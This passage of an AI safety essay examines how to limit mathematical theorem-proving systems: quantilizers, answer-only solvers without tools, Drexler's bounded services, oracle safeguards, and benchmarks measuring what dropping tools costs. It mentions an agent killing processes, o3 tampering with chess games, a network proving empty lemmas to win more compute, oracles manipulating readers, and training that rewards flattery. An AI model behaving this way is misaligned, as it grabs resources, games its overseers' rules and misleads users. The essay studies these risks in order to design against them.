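The guarantee does not protect against harmful actions that are common in the distribution. Suppose 2% of the people it is drawn from would kill a rival program to free up a shared machine, and this is the most useful action. With q at 0.01, the quantilizer chooses only from the top 1% of actions, all of which involve killing the program. Engineers do kill stray processes, so a quantilizer based on their habits might have behaved much like the Mythos 5 mathematics agents. A distribution taken from an existing AI system could be worse, as o3's repeated tampering with its chess games suggests.

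It is also hard to check that a dangerous action is as rare as one in a million, because about 95% confidence would require seeing no dangerous actions in three million samples. A solver also makes many choices, so small risks add up. If it has a one in 10,000 chance of taking the dangerous action at each choice, the chance that it does so at least once in 10,000 choices is about 63%.

A quantilizer can also build a harmful plan out of ordinary steps. Such a plan might consist of 20 commands, each of which a person would give half the time in that situation. A person would carry out the whole plan by chance about once in a million tries. If the quantilizer chooses one command at a time with q at 0.5, and each command in the plan looks better than the alternatives, it carries out the whole plan every time. If it chooses among complete plans instead, it is at most twice as likely as a person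 to carry out the harmful one, but this requires a trusted distribution over complete plans. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

For mathematics, the main drawback is that the limit applies to improbable good ideas as much as to improbable disasters. Suppose one in a billion attempts by human mathematicians would contain the idea that a proof needs. With q at 0.01, the quantilizer has at most a one-in-ten-million chance of producing it. To raise that chance to a half, the developers would have to reduce q to about two in a billion. But then a disastrous action that one person in a million would take could become certain.

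A developer could largely avoid this drawback by quantilizing only the solver's commands and letting it search freely for proofs. An odd line of proof does little harm compared with what an odd command might do. MIRI mentions a similar idea, a quantilizer that has a low impact in one specified domain rather than everywhere. Here the domain would be the host machine and whatever it connects to.

### Solvers that only give answers

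If the solver doesn't need commands, developers can leave them out. An answer-only solver is a fixed program that receives a theorem and returns candidate proofs. It has no tools or network access, and it keeps nothing between problems. It may contain a neural network of any size, but its search is answer search, so the case for its safety is that it has no way to act to get resources. Even if it represented that a second computer would help, it could only write more lines of proof. This denies Reach for everything except the evaluator.

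Drexler places this design in a wider setting, predicting that companies will mostly use AI for services of limited scope and duration, such as translating a text or designing a part. He accepts Minsky's chess example but points out that Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of goals, not all goals, and that it concerns agents with goals about the future. A translation program has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating, however much intelligence goes into the translation. Drexler says theorem-proving systems are not agents in any conventional sense.

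Drexler draws hope from the orthogonality thesis, which people usually cite as a cause for worry. He argues that if any level of intelligence can go with any goal, people can apply a superintelligent system to a small task with a clear end.

Drexler also accepts that AI systems will gain resources, but he expects this to happen because people will pay for more hardware to run systems that provide valuable services. A good theorem prover may therefore end up with far more computers than a bad one without seeking them. He compares this to the way an economy or an ecosystem grows without having a will.

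Part of his argument has turned out wrong. He expected developers to optimise each system for its own task, so that an efficient translator could never plan a route. The leading provers of 2026 are general models that can also write software and hold conversations. The advantage of having one model for everything has outweighed the pressure to remove unneeded abilities. His other argument still holds, because it doesn't depend on the system knowing little. A translator may know a great deal about the world and still only turn one text into another, because its limits come from how the program is connected to everything else.

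Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, make a related case for mathematics. A domain-specific oracle answers questions in only one field, usually as part of a larger system. Their examples are computer algebra systems, which work out integrals and solve equations. They suggest combining these with theorem provers so that users get a proof with each answer. They see hard-to-verify answers as the weakness of a mathematical oracle. A flaw in such an oracle is not very risky if people use it only for mathematics, but a larger AI system that relied on the oracle could exploit the flaw to manipulate its users.

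### How an answer can still have effects

A neural network may search in ways its designers never specified. *Mild optimization* discusses the possibility that a system contains further, unintended optimisers, which it calls daemons, and argues that any bound on optimisation intensity should count their effort too. For example, the outer program may test exactly a million proof steps while the network inside it does its own planning before suggesting each one.

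An unintended optimiser is less of a concern inside an answer-only solver, because it can affect the world only through the text of a proof. But the surrounding program may respond to that text. For example, if the program gives ten times as many attempts to any problem on which the network has proved a lemma, the network can get more computing by proving easy lemmas that lead nowhere. Training on finished proofs might reinforce this if the extra attempts sometimes succeed. Fixing the number of attempts before the run starts removes the incentive. Because a Lean proof is computer code, developers also have to prevent it from affecting the computer that processes it in any other way.

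A solver's answers can also influence the people who read them. Sarma and Hay quote an earlier warning that a superintelligent oracle could find each person's weaknesses and talk them into giving it power. They list proposed safeguards, including resetting the oracle after each question and allowing it to answer only yes or no. Mathematicians would not accept yes-or-no answers, because they want proofs. A yes or no is one bit of information, while Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was about two billion bits, based on International Business Times's figure of roughly 239 million bytes. Most of that was Lean code that nobody reads, so it offered little opportunity for persuasion. An oracle could more easily persuade people through the informal explanations they do read.

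Drexler suggests removing the incentive to persuade. Suppose advice is worth 10 to anyone who follows it, and half of readers follow it when the wording is plain, but nine in ten do when it is flattering. If developers train a system on actual results, the plain version scores an average of 5 and the flattering one 9, so the system learns to flatter. If they instead score the advice as if every reader followed it, both versions score 10 and training no longer rewards flattery. Drexler adds that competition may still favour flattering systems, because customers may prefer them. A developer of theorem provers could apply his idea by scoring each explanation on whether its argument is correct, regardless of whether it convinced readers.

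### What doing without tools costs

Developers give solvers tools because solvers with tools prove more theorems. *AutoformBench* tested models with and without tools on 230 tasks, each with a single gap to fill. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 163 when it could work with Lean over many turns, and 6 when it had to write the whole proof in one reply without tools. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 148 and 3 under the same two conditions. A developer who used either model as an answer-only solver of this kind would lose more than 95% of the solutions to these tasks.

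The comparison unnecessarily disadvantages the models without tools, because they also had no chance to revise. Arnal and colleagues separated some of these effects by removing one tool at a time on their set of 72 problems. The models could run snippets of Lean code, build the whole project to see the compiler's errors, and search Lean's mathematical library with Loogle.

| What the model could use | Solved by GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved by Gemini 3.7 Flash |
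|---|---|---|
| All tools (three runs) | 43, 44, 43 | 38, 36, 38 |
| All except running scraps of Lean | 45 | 36 |
| All except Loogle | 44 | 35 |
| All except building the project | 39 | 24 |
| Neither way of running Lean | 4 | 1 |
| Files only | 1 | 1 |

Almost all the benefit came from finding out whether Lean accepted the code. This feedback gives a model much less access than a general command line would. None of these models had a general command line, and none of the tools had network access. A fixed program can supply the same feedback by running the checker itself and passing back the errors, as LEAP does. Liu and colleagues explain that feedback helps so much because, without it, a model has to guess what remains to be proved after each step. The earlier *Ax-Prover* (2025) found that access to Lean's tools more than doubled what the same model could prove alone.

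Outside formal proof, the benefit of tools varies a lot. *MathConstraint* (2026) tested models on combinatorial problems, with and without limited use of sandboxed Python. With Python, Claude 4.6 Sonnet's score rose from 18.5% to 70.5%, and GPT-5.5's from 66.9% to 80.9%. GPT-5.5 without tools did almost as well as Claude with them. In *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026), access to the algebra system SageMath raised solve rates by 1.5 to 27.8 percentage points, with an average of 9.7. The models also used 4.5 to 99 times as many tokens, so some of the gain may have come from working longer.

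A developer could therefore keep the safety of an answer-only solver and use a stronger model to make up for the lack of tools. OpenAI's Olympiad system, for example, reached a gold-medal score in 2025 without tools or internet access. But the stronger model would usually do better still with tools, and a competitor may be willing to add them. Even the agent in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), which is meant to be as simple as possible, includes the Lean compiler and allows web search, though only a fixed number of times before each attempt.

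The drawbacks and benefits of web search both depend on the task. A query is a message to somebody else's computer, so it gives a solver a little Reach. The *AutoformBench* models did well without web search, but they were proving known theorems, and some of them barely needed help with the mathematics. Removing the textbook that contained the informal proof reduced Claude Opus 5's total only from 204 to 200. New results may depend more on looking things up and running experiments. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) collected 100 research-level questions from 49 mathematicians, and the best single run rose from 44 correct answers in the first stage to 91 in the fourth, when the model could search the web and run code. Other things may have changed between the stages, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the tools.
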